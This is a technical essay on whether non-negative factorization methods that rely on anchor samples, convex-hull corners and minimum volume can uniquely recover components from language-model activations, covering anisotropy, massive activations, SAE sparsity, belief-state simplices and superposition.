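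The half-space condition still holds after any invertible change of coordinates. If each sample $y$ becomes $Ry$, replacing $z$ with $(R^{-1})^{\top}z$ keeps all the inner products the same. Any finite set of samples that meets the condition has non-negative coordinates along some set of axes, though the axes may not be perpendicular. But zeros in the profiles depend on the axes, so theorems that rely on them make more sense for neurons than for the residual stream.

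### The shared mean direction

Brzozowski and Chung clustered activations from the residual stream of Pythia-160m and compared the directions of the cluster centres using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The average cosine fell from 0.362 to 0.002 when they centred the activations. For DINOv2, a vision network, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001 on patches from pictures of rabbits. They were studying how a shared mean inflates stability scores, but the figures also show that uncentred activations have a large part in common. Centring removes that part, and the half-space condition can't hold afterwards.

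Other researchers have found much higher averages, which they describe as anisotropy (the tendency of vectors to favour some directions). *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared random pairs of hidden states in 21 language models, using sentences in ten languages. The average cosine exceeded 0.85 around the middle of every model, and reached 0.99 in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. In most model families, it rose quickly in the early layers and dropped sharply in the last two. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) also describes a sudden increase at the second layer of several Llama models, followed by a decrease.

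The result depends heavily on which vectors researchers compare. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) uses the last hidden state of each prompt and reports average cosines of about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model but 0.8 for a Pythia model. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), the final internal states of Mamba, a non-transformer language model, had an average cosine of 0.9999 across ten unrelated sentences. Averaging Mamba's outputs over each sentence instead gave 0.453.

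### Why a high average isn't enough

Papers on anisotropy often say that the vectors lie in a "narrow cone". *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) used this phrase for the word embeddings of language models. The half-space condition would hold if every vector lay within, say, 60 degrees of one direction. But a high average cosine only means that typical pairs of vectors point in similar directions, so it doesn't guarantee that every sample meets the condition.

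The average cosine between pairs of samples limits how many exceptions there can be. Let $\bar u$ be the average of the samples after each is scaled to length 1. In a large data set, the average cosine between pairs is almost exactly $\|\bar u\|^2$, and the average cosine between a sample and $\bar u$ is $\|\bar u\|$. Since no cosine exceeds 1, the share of samples with a zero or negative cosine with $\bar u$ is at most $1 - \|\bar u\|$.

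| Average cosine between pairs | Average cosine with the mean direction | Largest possible share at 90 degrees or more from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.362 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.85 | 0.92 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.5% |

Even an average of 0.99 therefore allows 5,000 exceptions among a million tokens, and just two samples pointing in exactly opposite directions violate the condition. But an exception to the mean direction doesn't prove a violation, because a different $z$ may work. The figures for cluster centres are even weaker evidence, because averaging within a cluster can hide exceptions.

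A simple direct test would be to check the inner product of every sample with $\bar u$ and, if any were zero or negative, run the linear program that Gillis and Kumar describe. None of the studies above reports such a test. For the ten Mamba states, the reported average and spread suggest that all pairwise cosines are positive. If they are, the states satisfy the condition, because any one of them can serve as $z$.

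But this means little with only ten samples. Linearly independent samples always satisfy the condition, because we can solve $z \cdot y_i = 1$ for all of them at once. Even with twice as many samples as dimensions, random directions satisfy it half the time, so a useful test needs many times more samples than dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer, so the 200 sentences that Shafran and colleagues used would probably satisfy the condition automatically unless they averaged more than 70 tokens each.

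### A few enormous activations

Some tokens have activations thousands of times larger than normal in a few coordinates. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest values in 24 open models run on the same 5,000 texts. In 22 of the models, the largest value was in the residual stream. The table also gives the median size of the entries in one token vector containing an extreme value.

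| Model | Largest activation | Median in the same vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | 0.225 |

Sun and colleagues found that one or two early blocks add these values to the residual stream. The values persist through the middle layers until late blocks cancel them. The affected coordinates rise together in nearly fixed proportions, so the affected tokens have almost the same vector regardless of the text.

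Training therefore makes a few residual-stream coordinates special, although the architecture doesn't require it. The effect is also hard to remove. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested small models with a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outlier reappeared in that channel at the start token.

Too few tokens have these values to explain an average cosine of 0.99 across random pairs, but these tokens could still distort a search for corners. Successive projection selects the longest sample first, so without scaling it would select one of them. Scaling removes the difference in length, but the token still points in an unusual direction and may well remain a corner. Sun and colleagues find that such nearly constant vectors act like fixed parameters of the model, so a component built on one would probably be real but would tell us little about the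 text.

### Why almost every sample can be a corner

After suitable scaling, the extreme rays of the cone become the corners of the samples' convex hull. With three pollution sources, the hull is a flat polygon and most samples lie inside it. In high dimensions, most samples no longer lie inside the hull.

1. Then $x$ is a weighted average of them, $x = \sum_i a_i y_i$, with non-negative weights $a_i$ that sum to one.
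2. Taking the inner product with $x$ gives $\|x\|^2 = \sum_i a_i\,(x \cdot y_i)$. An average can't exceed its largest term, so at least one other sample has $x \cdot y_i \ge \|x\|^2$.
3. Now suppose that all entries are independent standard normal numbers in $d$ dimensions. The length of $x$ is then close to $\sqrt d$, and each $x \cdot y_i$ varies around zero with standard deviation $\|x\|$. So at least one of these products must be about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations above its mean.

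For $d = 100$, that means ten standard deviations, which has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-24}$, so with far fewer than $10^{23}$ samples, $x$ is almost certainly a corner.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi for samples spread uniformly through a ball. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new sample falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones goes to zero if

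$$N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

Each sample in a data set is "new" relative to the others, so below this threshold almost all of them are corners.

| Dimensions | Minimum number of samples |
|---|---|
| 50 | 670,000 |
| 100 | $1.1 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 768 (residual stream of Pythia-160m) | $5 \times 10^{112}$ |
| 4,096 (residual stream of Qwen3-8B) | $8 \times 10^{612}$ |

Even 100 dimensions would require 11 trillion samples, nearly a third as many as the roughly 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's training data. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) also concludes that the number of samples must grow at least exponentially with the dimension.

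Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real activations, even though these aren't spread evenly through a ball. They used ResNet-18, an image-recognition network whose final layer has 512 coordinates, and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of a million training images from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The share was 90% with 10 randomly chosen coordinates, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. These activations are averages of ReLU outputs, so they satisfy the half-space condition, but most samples are still likely to be corners. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise finds test images outside the training hull in a learned space of 64 dimensions.

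A language model's output weights offer an indirect comparison. Each word or word piece has its own weight vector, and if the model adds no constant to the words' scores, a word whose vector lies inside the hull of the others can never be the top prediction. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) provides an exact test for such words and rarely finds any. So nearly all of these weight vectors are probably corners of the hull, although this doesn't show that activations behave the same way.

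### What anchor samples change

High dimension alone doesn't make every sample a corner. If each of 100 components has an exact anchor sample, every mixture lies inside the simplex that the anchors span, whether the layer has 100 dimensions or 10,000.

However, a little noise can turn most of the mixtures into corners too. Suppose 10 components have perfect anchors in 768 dimensions, and independent random noise is added to each of 100,000 samples. Each sample's noise points in its own direction, nearly at right angles to the simplex. Along that direction, the samples' true positions differ by only about 11% of the greatest distance between any two of them, and the other samples' noise reaches only about 16% of the length of a noise vector. So if the noise vectors are longer than roughly 13% of that greatest distance, most samples lie beyond all the others in their own noise direction, which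 makes them corners. For activations, "noise" includes everything that the $K$ components don't explain.

The hull therefore barely narrows the search. GeomNMF selects its profiles from the hull's corners, and if all 100,000 samples are corners, there are about $10^{342}$ possible sets of 100. The cone-collapse algorithm of Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón would return most of the samples as corners. Successive projection would still return 100 samples quickly, whether or not they were anchors.

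### Reducing the dimension first

The number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Balestriero and colleagues simulated samples from a four-dimensional flat space inside larger ones, and the size of the larger space did not change how many were needed. But for a curve that winds through all the dimensions, the samples needed grew exponentially with the dimension, even though a single number specifies each point on the curve. Activations on a simple but curved surface would therefore still be a problem.

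If the data come from $K$ components with linearly independent profiles and no noise, they lie in a $K$-dimensional space, and an analyst can project them onto it without losing any corners. For real activations, analysts usually keep the directions with the largest variance. This assumes that the components differ along those directions and that the remaining variation is noise.

Dropping a channel that varies little can remove a corner. For example, the profiles (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0.1) are three separate corners. Without the third channel, which varies least, the third profile becomes (1, 1), an equal mixture of the other two.

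Holmström and colleagues found that two principal components accounted for 98% of the variance in the middle layers of the Qwen3 models. A classifier that used only these two directions identified a token's language no better than chance, while one that used the remaining directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. Keeping only these two directions would therefore have removed any component that represented a language.

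Very large activations may partly explain why so few directions hold so much variance. If every entry of an ordinary 4,096-dimensional vector were about 3, a single activation of 17,664 would contribute as much to the sum of squares as 8,000 such vectors.

Keeping more directions preserves more components but again produces too many corners. In OPT-6.7B, an older language model, capturing 98% of the variance took 3,477 of 4,096 directions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) estimates that what a single layer adds to Llama's residual stream occupies about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. Even at 500 dimensions, the ball formula gives a minimum of about $4 \times 10^{72}$ samples. Reducing the data to 20 or 30 dimensions would not work either, because 100 linearly independent profiles become linearly dependent in any space with fewer than 100 dimensions.

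## Does any input or neuron belong to one component alone?

For activations, separability means that every component has a token at which it alone is active, or a neuron to which it alone contributes. In SAE decompositions, dozens of components are usually active at each token, so the first condition is very unlikely to hold. There is less evidence about neurons, and it is harder to interpret. The clearest examples of corners come from networks that process artificial text, because researchers know the text's hidden structure.

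### Two meanings of "dense"

An activation vector can be dense because many neurons are non-zero or because many components are active. Only having many active components is a problem for anchor samples.

Suppose a component has the profile (2, −1, 3). A sample with two units of it and nothing else is (4, −2, 6), which is a perfect anchor sample even though every neuron is non-zero. Now suppose two components have the profiles (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The sample (1, 1, 0, 0) is a mixture of both components, although half of its values are zero.

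### The chance of being alone

Suppose there are $K$ components and each is active with probability $p$, independently of the others. A given component is the only active one with probability

$$p\,(1-p)^{K-1} \approx p\,e^{-m}$$

where $m = Kp$ is the average number of active components, and the approximation holds for small $p$.

With 6 components that are each active 20% of the time, a given component is the only active one in about 6.6% of samples. An analyst would need about 37 samples, on average, to find such a sample, or anchor, for each component. With 1,000 components that are each active 2% of the time, 20 are active in a typical sample, and a given component is the only active one in about 3 samples per 100 billion. Finding an anchor for all 1,000 would take about 220 billion samples on average.

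The chance drops this sharply because it decreases exponentially with $m$. Each extra component in the average sample divides it by about 2.7, so collecting more data helps very little.

### Settling for dominance

GeomNMF needs only nearly pure samples. To see how much this helps, suppose the contributions of active components follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. A given component then supplies more than a share $s$ of the total with probability $p\,(1-sp)^{K-1}$.

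| The component supplies | 6 components, each active 20% of the time | 1,000 components, each active 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 6.6% | 3 in 100 billion |
| more than 80% | 8.4% | 2 in a billion |
| more than half | 12% | 9 in 10 million |

Lowering the purity standard to half raises the chance about 25,000-fold in the larger case, but the chance stays below one in a million, and profiles estimated from half-pure samples would be badly wrong. A distribution with more extreme values would help more, because one component would then often be much larger than the rest. Even with few components, one rarely dominates. In the Greenland study, each of the six exceeded 80% on less than 1% of days.

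### What correlation changes

Components in real text are not independent, and dependence can raise or lower these figures, including those for the 1,000 components that are each active 2% of the time.

- **Quiet tokens.** Suppose 1% of tokens are quiet, so that each component is active at only 0.1% of them. A given component is then alone in about 4 samples per million, which is 100,000 times as often as under independence.
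- **Groups.** Suppose the components form 20 groups of 50, and exactly one component from each group is active at every token. The average is still 20, but no component is ever alone.
- **Companions.** If a component for dogs is never active without a component for animals, it has no anchor sample, however rare both are.

Language plausibly contains all three patterns. For example, every word has a part of speech and belongs to a language, which resembles the groups. The average number of active components is therefore not enough to determine whether anchor samples exist.

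Frequent mixing is also less of a problem for the sufficiently scattered condition, which depends on components being absent. A component that is active in 2% of samples is zero in the other 98%, and the random matrices that Fu and colleagues tested usually met the condition with far fewer zeros. Minimum volume could therefore still identify the components without any anchor samples, provided that their profiles are linearly independent and the components aren't absent from the same samples too often.

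### How many components do SAEs find?

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports measurements for 44 published SAEs, including two for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Levinson's *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a figure for Gemma-2-9B, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models.

| Model | Dictionary entries | Active entries per token | Variance left unexplained |
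|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | about 16,000 | 38 | 22.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | about 16,000 | 76 | 18.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | about 16,000 | 68 | not given |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | about 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 | not given |

If 38 of 16,384 entries were active on average and all were independent, a given entry would be alone at about 5 tokens in $10^{20}$. The average would have to fall to about 6 for it to be alone once in a million tokens, or to about 14 for once in a billion. So unless the components are strongly correlated, anchor samples would be common only if the SAE counts were several times too high.

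The counts could be that wrong, because they depend on the SAE. The two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B give counts that differ by a factor of two on the same layer. Qwen-Scope sets its counts of 50 and 100 in advance. Its SAEs keep that number of the largest entries at every token and set the others to zero, so they can't give a count of one even for a token that has only one active component.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that an SAE can also split one component of the network into several entries, which inflates the count of components. They also cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score on these evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the entries, or their number, match the network's components.

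The true count could instead be higher than the number of active SAE entries, because SAEs leave some variance unexplained. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), SAEs for Gemma-2-2B left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22 on the study's prompts. Some of this variance may be noise, but some may come from components that the dictionaries lack, so a token with only one active SAE entry could still be a mixture of components.

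### Components that are almost always on

If one component, such as a regional background in air data, is active in every sample, no other component can have an anchor. In activations, dense SAE entries, which are active at a large share of tokens, could have the same effect.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense entries, which are active at more than 10% of tokens, in Gemma 2 2B. To check whether SAE training creates them, they removed the directions that these entries span from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense entries. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary entries, the new SAE learned dense entries again. The activations therefore seem to contain something that is active much of the time.

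Some of these entries track the position in a sentence or paragraph, distinguish content words from function words, or affect how certain the model is about the next token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes similar entries for GPT-2 Small. The two densest were active at about 40% and 35% of tokens, one more often later in the text and the other more often earlier. Every token has a position, so such a component is probably present in every text.

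At layer 25, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found 21 dense entries that promote or suppress next tokens with a particular first letter. These made up 20% of the dense entries, which implies a total of about 105. If all 105 were independent and each was active at just 10% of tokens, only about 16 tokens in a million would have none of them active.

Many dense entries also come in pairs with nearly opposite profiles. The network may be using a single direction with both positive and negative values, which the SAE needs two entries to represent because its weights can't be negative. Exactly opposite profiles $h$ and $-h$ would violate the half-space condition, because no vector $z$ can have a positive inner product with both. Their cone would then have no tip.

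An SAE adds the same learned vector, its offset, to every reconstruction, so the opposite pair may describe deviations from that offset rather than activations that point in opposite directions. If we keep the offset, the data may still lie in a half-space, but the offset is then itself a component that is always active. If we subtract it, the opposite pairs remain and the cone has no tip.

Researchers could remove the dense directions before searching for corners, as Sun, Stolfo and colleagues did before retraining. A sample would then only need to be pure in what remains. But removing these directions could remove parts of other profiles and may discard real components. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense entries and suspect that some are noisy combinations of sparse components.

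### Neurons that serve one component

An anchor neuron is an anchor channel in a network, a neuron that only one component contributes to. It tracks that component no matter how many others are active on the same token. But two components can't share an anchor neuron, so a layer with more components than neurons can't have one for each.

Some evidence suggests that individual neurons specialize. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 and 2016, researchers studying recurrent networks, an older type that reads text one step at a time, found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation. However, an anchor neuron must respond to only one component, and a neuron that closely tracks quotation marks can still respond weakly to other things. Searching for the texts that activate a neuron most strongly is poorly suited to ruling out these weak responses.

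The main evidence against anchor neurons is that many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation, but Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation can have the same effect. Suppose two components have the profiles (1, 1) and (1, −1) across two neurons. Both neurons respond to both components, so neither is an anchor, even though there are as many neurons as components and the profiles are at right angles. Polysemantic neurons therefore don't show that a layer has more components than neurons.

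A factorization can also create apparent anchors, for example through the 1% cutoff that Shafran and colleagues apply to their profiles. If 100 profiles each kept a random 1% of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer, each would have about 143 neurons, and about 53 of these would appear in no other profile. The cutoff alone would make every component seem to have dozens of anchor neurons.

Even real anchor neurons might not be corners if profiles have both positive and negative values. Some other neurons' activation columns are then combinations of the anchor columns with some negative weights, so they can lie outside the anchors' cone.

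In the residual stream, anchor channels have no meaning because the axes are arbitrary. Rotating the profiles (1, 1) and (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), so each component gains an anchor channel. But the alternative profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1) lose their anchor channels under the same rotation. Any set of perpendicular profiles has anchor channels in some coordinate system, so we can't use them to tell which set is right.

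### Text with known corners

The best evidence for corners in activations comes from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Someone who sees only the tokens can work out the probability of each state, and this list of probabilities is called their belief state. Its entries are non-negative and sum to one, so belief states lie in a simplex, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

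Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers represent these beliefs. They trained a small transformer to predict text from a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct belief state. The mapped activations formed the triangular fractal that the theory predicted. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern disappeared.

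In the notation used here, the result suggests that an activation is approximately

$$y = \sum_{k} b_k h_k + c, \qquad b_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k b_k = 1$$

where $b_k$ is the probability of state $k$ and $c$ is a constant vector. Because the probabilities sum to one, we can add $c$ to every profile and drop it from the formula. An anchor sample is a text that leaves no doubt about the hidden state.

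Whether such texts exist depends on the process. Shai, Marzen and colleagues introduce their method with a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. If a reader sees 00, the first 0 must have been the random digit, so the state is certain and the sample is at a corner. In Mess3, no sample is exactly at a corner. Its published transition probabilities imply that the belief in one state can approach but never exceed 98.9%. About 17% of texts start with three As, which is enough to raise the belief to 98.8%, so nearly pure samples would be common enough for a search for corners. The triangle formed by the purest samples is only about 1.6% smaller than the true one.

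We also can't call these corners the true ones, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same text, as Shai, Marzen and colleagues note. All of Mess3's transition probabilities are positive, so we can move the corners slightly and adjust the probabilities to get another valid three-state model with exactly the same output. This is the same freedom to choose $Q$ as before. The transformer is trained only on the text, so nothing in its training distinguishes the two sets of corners.

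The experiment is also supervised, because the linear map was fitted to known beliefs. It shows that a simplex is present, but not that GeomNMF or minimum volume would have found it without labels.

### Several simplices at once

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains how such a geometry arises, describing attention as moving information within the simplex to build up the belief state. Later work also examines what happens when a text has several hidden variables.

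In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent processes whose outputs were combined into a single token. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, and the processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces.

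This is encouraging for interpretability but bad for finding anchor samples. The activation is a sum of five beliefs, so even when a text determines the state of one process, the other four can still contribute, as with the groups of components above, where at least one component from every group is always active. The profiles also aren't unique, because adding a fixed vector to all the profiles of one process and subtracting it from all those of another leaves every activation unchanged. At best, we can identify the positions of each simplex's corners relative to each other.

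Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, found the same separation for two processes that respond to each other's outputs. Linear maps recovered the beliefs about each process with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the network's representation of the belief about one process, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. The network therefore uses these representations, which a good linear fit alone wouldn't show.

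### From toy processes to ordinary language

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to six open language models that had not been trained on such processes. They used 40 hidden Markov models to generate prompts of 20,000 letters, and examined the last 5,000 positions, by which point the language models had learned to predict the pattern. Linear maps recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99, and changing the represented belief changed the predictions accordingly. But fitting the maps again required the true belief states, and the researchers leave unsupervised evidence to future work. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also reports that the simplex in a pretrained model looks noisy even when $R^2$ is high, which matters for methods that depend on a few extreme points.

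In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Gemma-2-2B generated it while Jerpelea pushed the model's activations along one of eight SAE directions, switching direction about every 20 tokens. A new transformer, trained only on this text, learned to track which direction was in use. A linear map identified the correct direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer, but its $R^2$ for the beliefs was only 0.49. After enough tokens with the same direction, an ideal observer's belief comes close to a corner, but the activation as a whole doesn't, because ordinary language takes up most of the residual stream.

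Levinson searched for simplices in Gemma-2-9B without planting any. Levinson grouped SAE entries with related profiles, fitted a simplex to each group's contribution, and found 13 candidates with three or four corners. Levinson then tested whether a sample's position in the simplex predicted the next token better than the best single SAE entry. Five candidates passed, either near the corners or in the interior. The reported p-values show no such advantage for three randomly assembled control groups.

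In a second, less convincing test, Levinson pushed activations towards chosen corners and checked whether the generated text changed as expected. The candidates scored between 0.12 and 0.42 and the controls between 0.15 and 0.36, so the ranges largely overlap. The best candidate seemed to represent grammatical person (first, second or third), but 8,258 of its 10,536 near-corner samples were at one corner, and a language model judge could rarely recognize that corner's supposed meaning. Levinson's description of the results as preliminary seems right, because the fitting method returns corners whether or not the network has distinct states there.

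### Choosing the inputs

Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over air-pollution analysts because they can choose their samples. They can write any prompt and run it as often as needed, whereas an analyst can't close a steel mill for an hour to measure traffic alone.

The obvious use is to write prompts that isolate a component. Always-on components make this difficult, but a researcher can avoid the problem by comparing two prompts. If samples $i$ and $i'$ differ only in the weight of component $k$, then

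$$y_i - y_{i'} = (W_{ik} - W_{i'k})\,h_k$$

If two samples differ in only one source, subtracting one from the other cancels everything they share and leaves that source's profile, up to scale and sign. Suppose a monitor near the steel mill reads (4, 2, 2) before the mill closes and (4, 2, 0) afterwards, with unchanged traffic. The difference, (0, 0, 2), is the mill's profile, even though traffic was active in both samples. This method doesn't need corners, and it works for profiles of any sign, even when there are more components than dimensions.

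Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues used a version of this method. They varied the output of one process while holding the other four fixed, then subtracted the average activation. They repeated this for many settings of the other four, and the remaining variation revealed the subspace for the varied process. Within that subspace, the other processes no longer obscure the corners, so the purity requirement applies to one process at a time.

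They could do this because they had built the processes. With ordinary text, nobody knows which edits change only one component. Replacing "dog" with "cat" changes the animal, but also the spelling, the associations and the likely next words, so the resulting difference in activations may also mix several components. Averaging over many pairs of prompts reduces accidental differences, but not those that always accompany the change.

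Designed inputs also can reveal only what researchers think to vary, whereas a factorization might reveal something unexpected, such as the titanium-rich dust over Greenland. The more artificial a prompt is, the less certain it is that the network represents the component the same way in ordinary text. For example, thousands of repetitions of three letters may produce a clean triangle that rarely appears in normal use. A profile measured with designed inputs therefore also needs to be checked on ordinary text.

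## What if there are more components than dimensions?

A $d$-dimensional layer can have at most $d$ linearly independent profiles. If it represents more than $d$ components, which is called superposition, some profiles must be linear combinations of others, and several steps of the uniqueness proofs fail. We may still be able to find the profiles, but even if we know them all exactly, the weights can be ambiguous.

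### The case for superposition

The smallest example has two components in one dimension, with the profiles 1 and −1. If both are rare, an activation of 3 almost certainly means three units of the first and none of the second. One ReLU can recover the first weight from the activation, and another can recover the second from the negated activation. They fail only when both components are active. For example, weights of 3 and 2 give an activation of 1. Shi and colleagues note that the share of variance the ReLUs leave unexplained falls to zero as the components become rarer, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each component's variance unexplained.

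Small networks can learn to represent more inputs than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained autoencoders to reconstruct many sparse inputs from a few dimensions. Each input got its own dimension, shared one or was dropped, depending on how rare and how important it was. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) supports some of these findings with upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error, which are tight when the inputs are very sparse.

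The evidence from language models is less direct. They have room for more components than dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Shi and colleagues describe a theory in which strong superposition makes a model's loss fall in proportion to $1/d$, an exponent of 1. The fitted exponent for open language models is close to this, at 0.91 ± 0.04. But the supporting measurements concern the output layer, so they don't show that superposition governs the loss throughout the network.

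Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition because a rotation or chance can also produce them. Shi and colleagues describe networks that had enough dimensions for every component, but random starting weights placed several components on the same neuron, and a sparsity penalty or noise kept them there. Counting components with an SAE, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) does, works only if the SAE has found the right ones. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) still considers it unclear whether superposition accurately describes how networks represent information.

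### Four corners in three dimensions

Suppose a layer has three dimensions and four components. We can name them after the points of the compass:

- **East:** (1, 0, 1)
- **North:** (0, 1, 1)
- **West:** (−1, 0, 1)
- **South:** (0, −1, 1)

Every profile has a 1 in the third channel, so the half-space condition holds. Dividing each sample by its third entry moves the samples onto a plane, where the profiles are the corners of a square, so no profile is a mixture of the others. If each component has an anchor sample, the corners of the rescaled data are the four profiles.

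The weights are a different matter, because

$$(1, 0, 1) + (-1, 0, 1) = (0, 0, 2) = (0, 1, 1) + (0, -1, 1)$$

East plus west gives the same activation as north plus south.

| Sample | Possible weights on east, north, west, south |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) only |
| (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 0, 0) only |
| (0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1), (½, ½, ½, ½) and infinitely many others |

A point inside a triangle is a mixture of the corners in exactly one way, but a point inside a square is a mixture of the corners in many ways. When $K > d$, $HH^{\top}$ has no inverse, so the formula for the weights, $YH^{\top}(HH^{\top})^{-1}$, can't be used. Minimizing volume can't select a set of profiles either, because the determinant of $HH^{\top}$ is zero for every candidate set.

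The argument about corners still holds when there are more components than dimensions, since it requires only that no profile lies in the cone of the others. There can be any number of corners. For example, forty profiles evenly spaced around a circle would form forty corners, but each would stick out beyond the line between its neighbours by only 1.2% of the circle's radius, so a little noise could hide it. More dimensions leave more room between corners. The shortage of anchor samples is therefore a more basic obstacle to finding profiles than superposition is.

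### When the weights are unique anyway

In the table, the sample (1, 1, 2) has unique weights because it lies on an edge of the square, between east and north. The sample (0, 0, 2) lies on a diagonal, so its weights are not unique. *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* (Donoho and Tanner, 2008) shows that if a sample's active profiles are linearly independent, its non-negative weights are unique exactly when those profiles span a face of the cone (a flat part of its boundary, such as an edge or a side).

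In three dimensions, only neighbouring corners share an edge. In higher dimensions, every pair of corners can share one, however many corners there are. For example, give each component a different number $t$ and the profile

$$h_t = (1,\ t,\ t^2,\ t^3,\ t^4)$$

There could be a thousand of these profiles in only five dimensions. Suppose a sample contains only components $a$ and $b$. The polynomial $(t-a)^2(t-b)^2$ is zero at $a$ and $b$ and positive everywhere else. Let $z$ be the vector of its five coefficients, so that $z \cdot h_t$ is the value of the polynomial at $t$. Then $z$ has an inner product of zero with the sample and a positive one with every profile except $h_a$ and $h_b$. Any other component with a positive weight would make the sample's inner product with $z$ positive, so no other component can be present. The weights of $a$ and $b$ are unique because their profiles are linearly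 independent.

A polytope is neighbourly if every set of corners up to a certain size spans a face. *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least $\ell_1$-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013) states Donoho and Tanner's best-known result about neighbourliness, which applies here to the polytope whose corners are the profiles and the origin. Every set of up to $m$ profiles spans a face if and only if, for every sample with at most $m$ active components, the true weights have a smaller sum than any other non-negative weights that produce the sample. Minimizing the sum of the weights, which is an easy computation, then recovers the true ones. This doesn't work in the compass example, because all the possible weights for (0, 0, 2) add up to 2.

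Random profiles do less well than these carefully designed ones. If their directions are symmetric around the origin, the weights are usually unique when fewer than about $2d - K$ components are active, according to Donoho and Tanner. With 768 dimensions and 1,000 components, about 536 can be active at once. The limit reaches zero at $K = 2d$, and with many more components the profiles usually surround the origin, which makes every sample's weights ambiguous. If the profiles share a common direction, as the uncentred activations in earlier studies suggest, they can all lie on one side of the origin, and this limit may not apply.

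Beyond that limit, uniqueness has to come from sparsity. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, explain the standard condition, which uses the spark of a dictionary: the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of profiles. If

$$\mathrm{spark}(H) > 2m$$

then no two different sets of weights with at most $m$ active components each can produce the same sample. If they did, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most $2m$ profiles that adds up to zero. The argument works for weights of any sign.

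The compass profiles have a spark of 4, so the condition guarantees unique weights only for $m = 1$. In 768 dimensions the spark can be as high as 769, which would allow 384 active components, far more than the 40 or so that SAEs typically use. However, computing the spark is NP-hard, and with noise the profiles must be far from dependent, not just independent. The easiest measure of this to check is the largest overlap between any two profiles, but when $K$ is much larger than $d$, it can guarantee recovery only up to roughly $\sqrt d$ active components, or about 28 in 768 dimensions.

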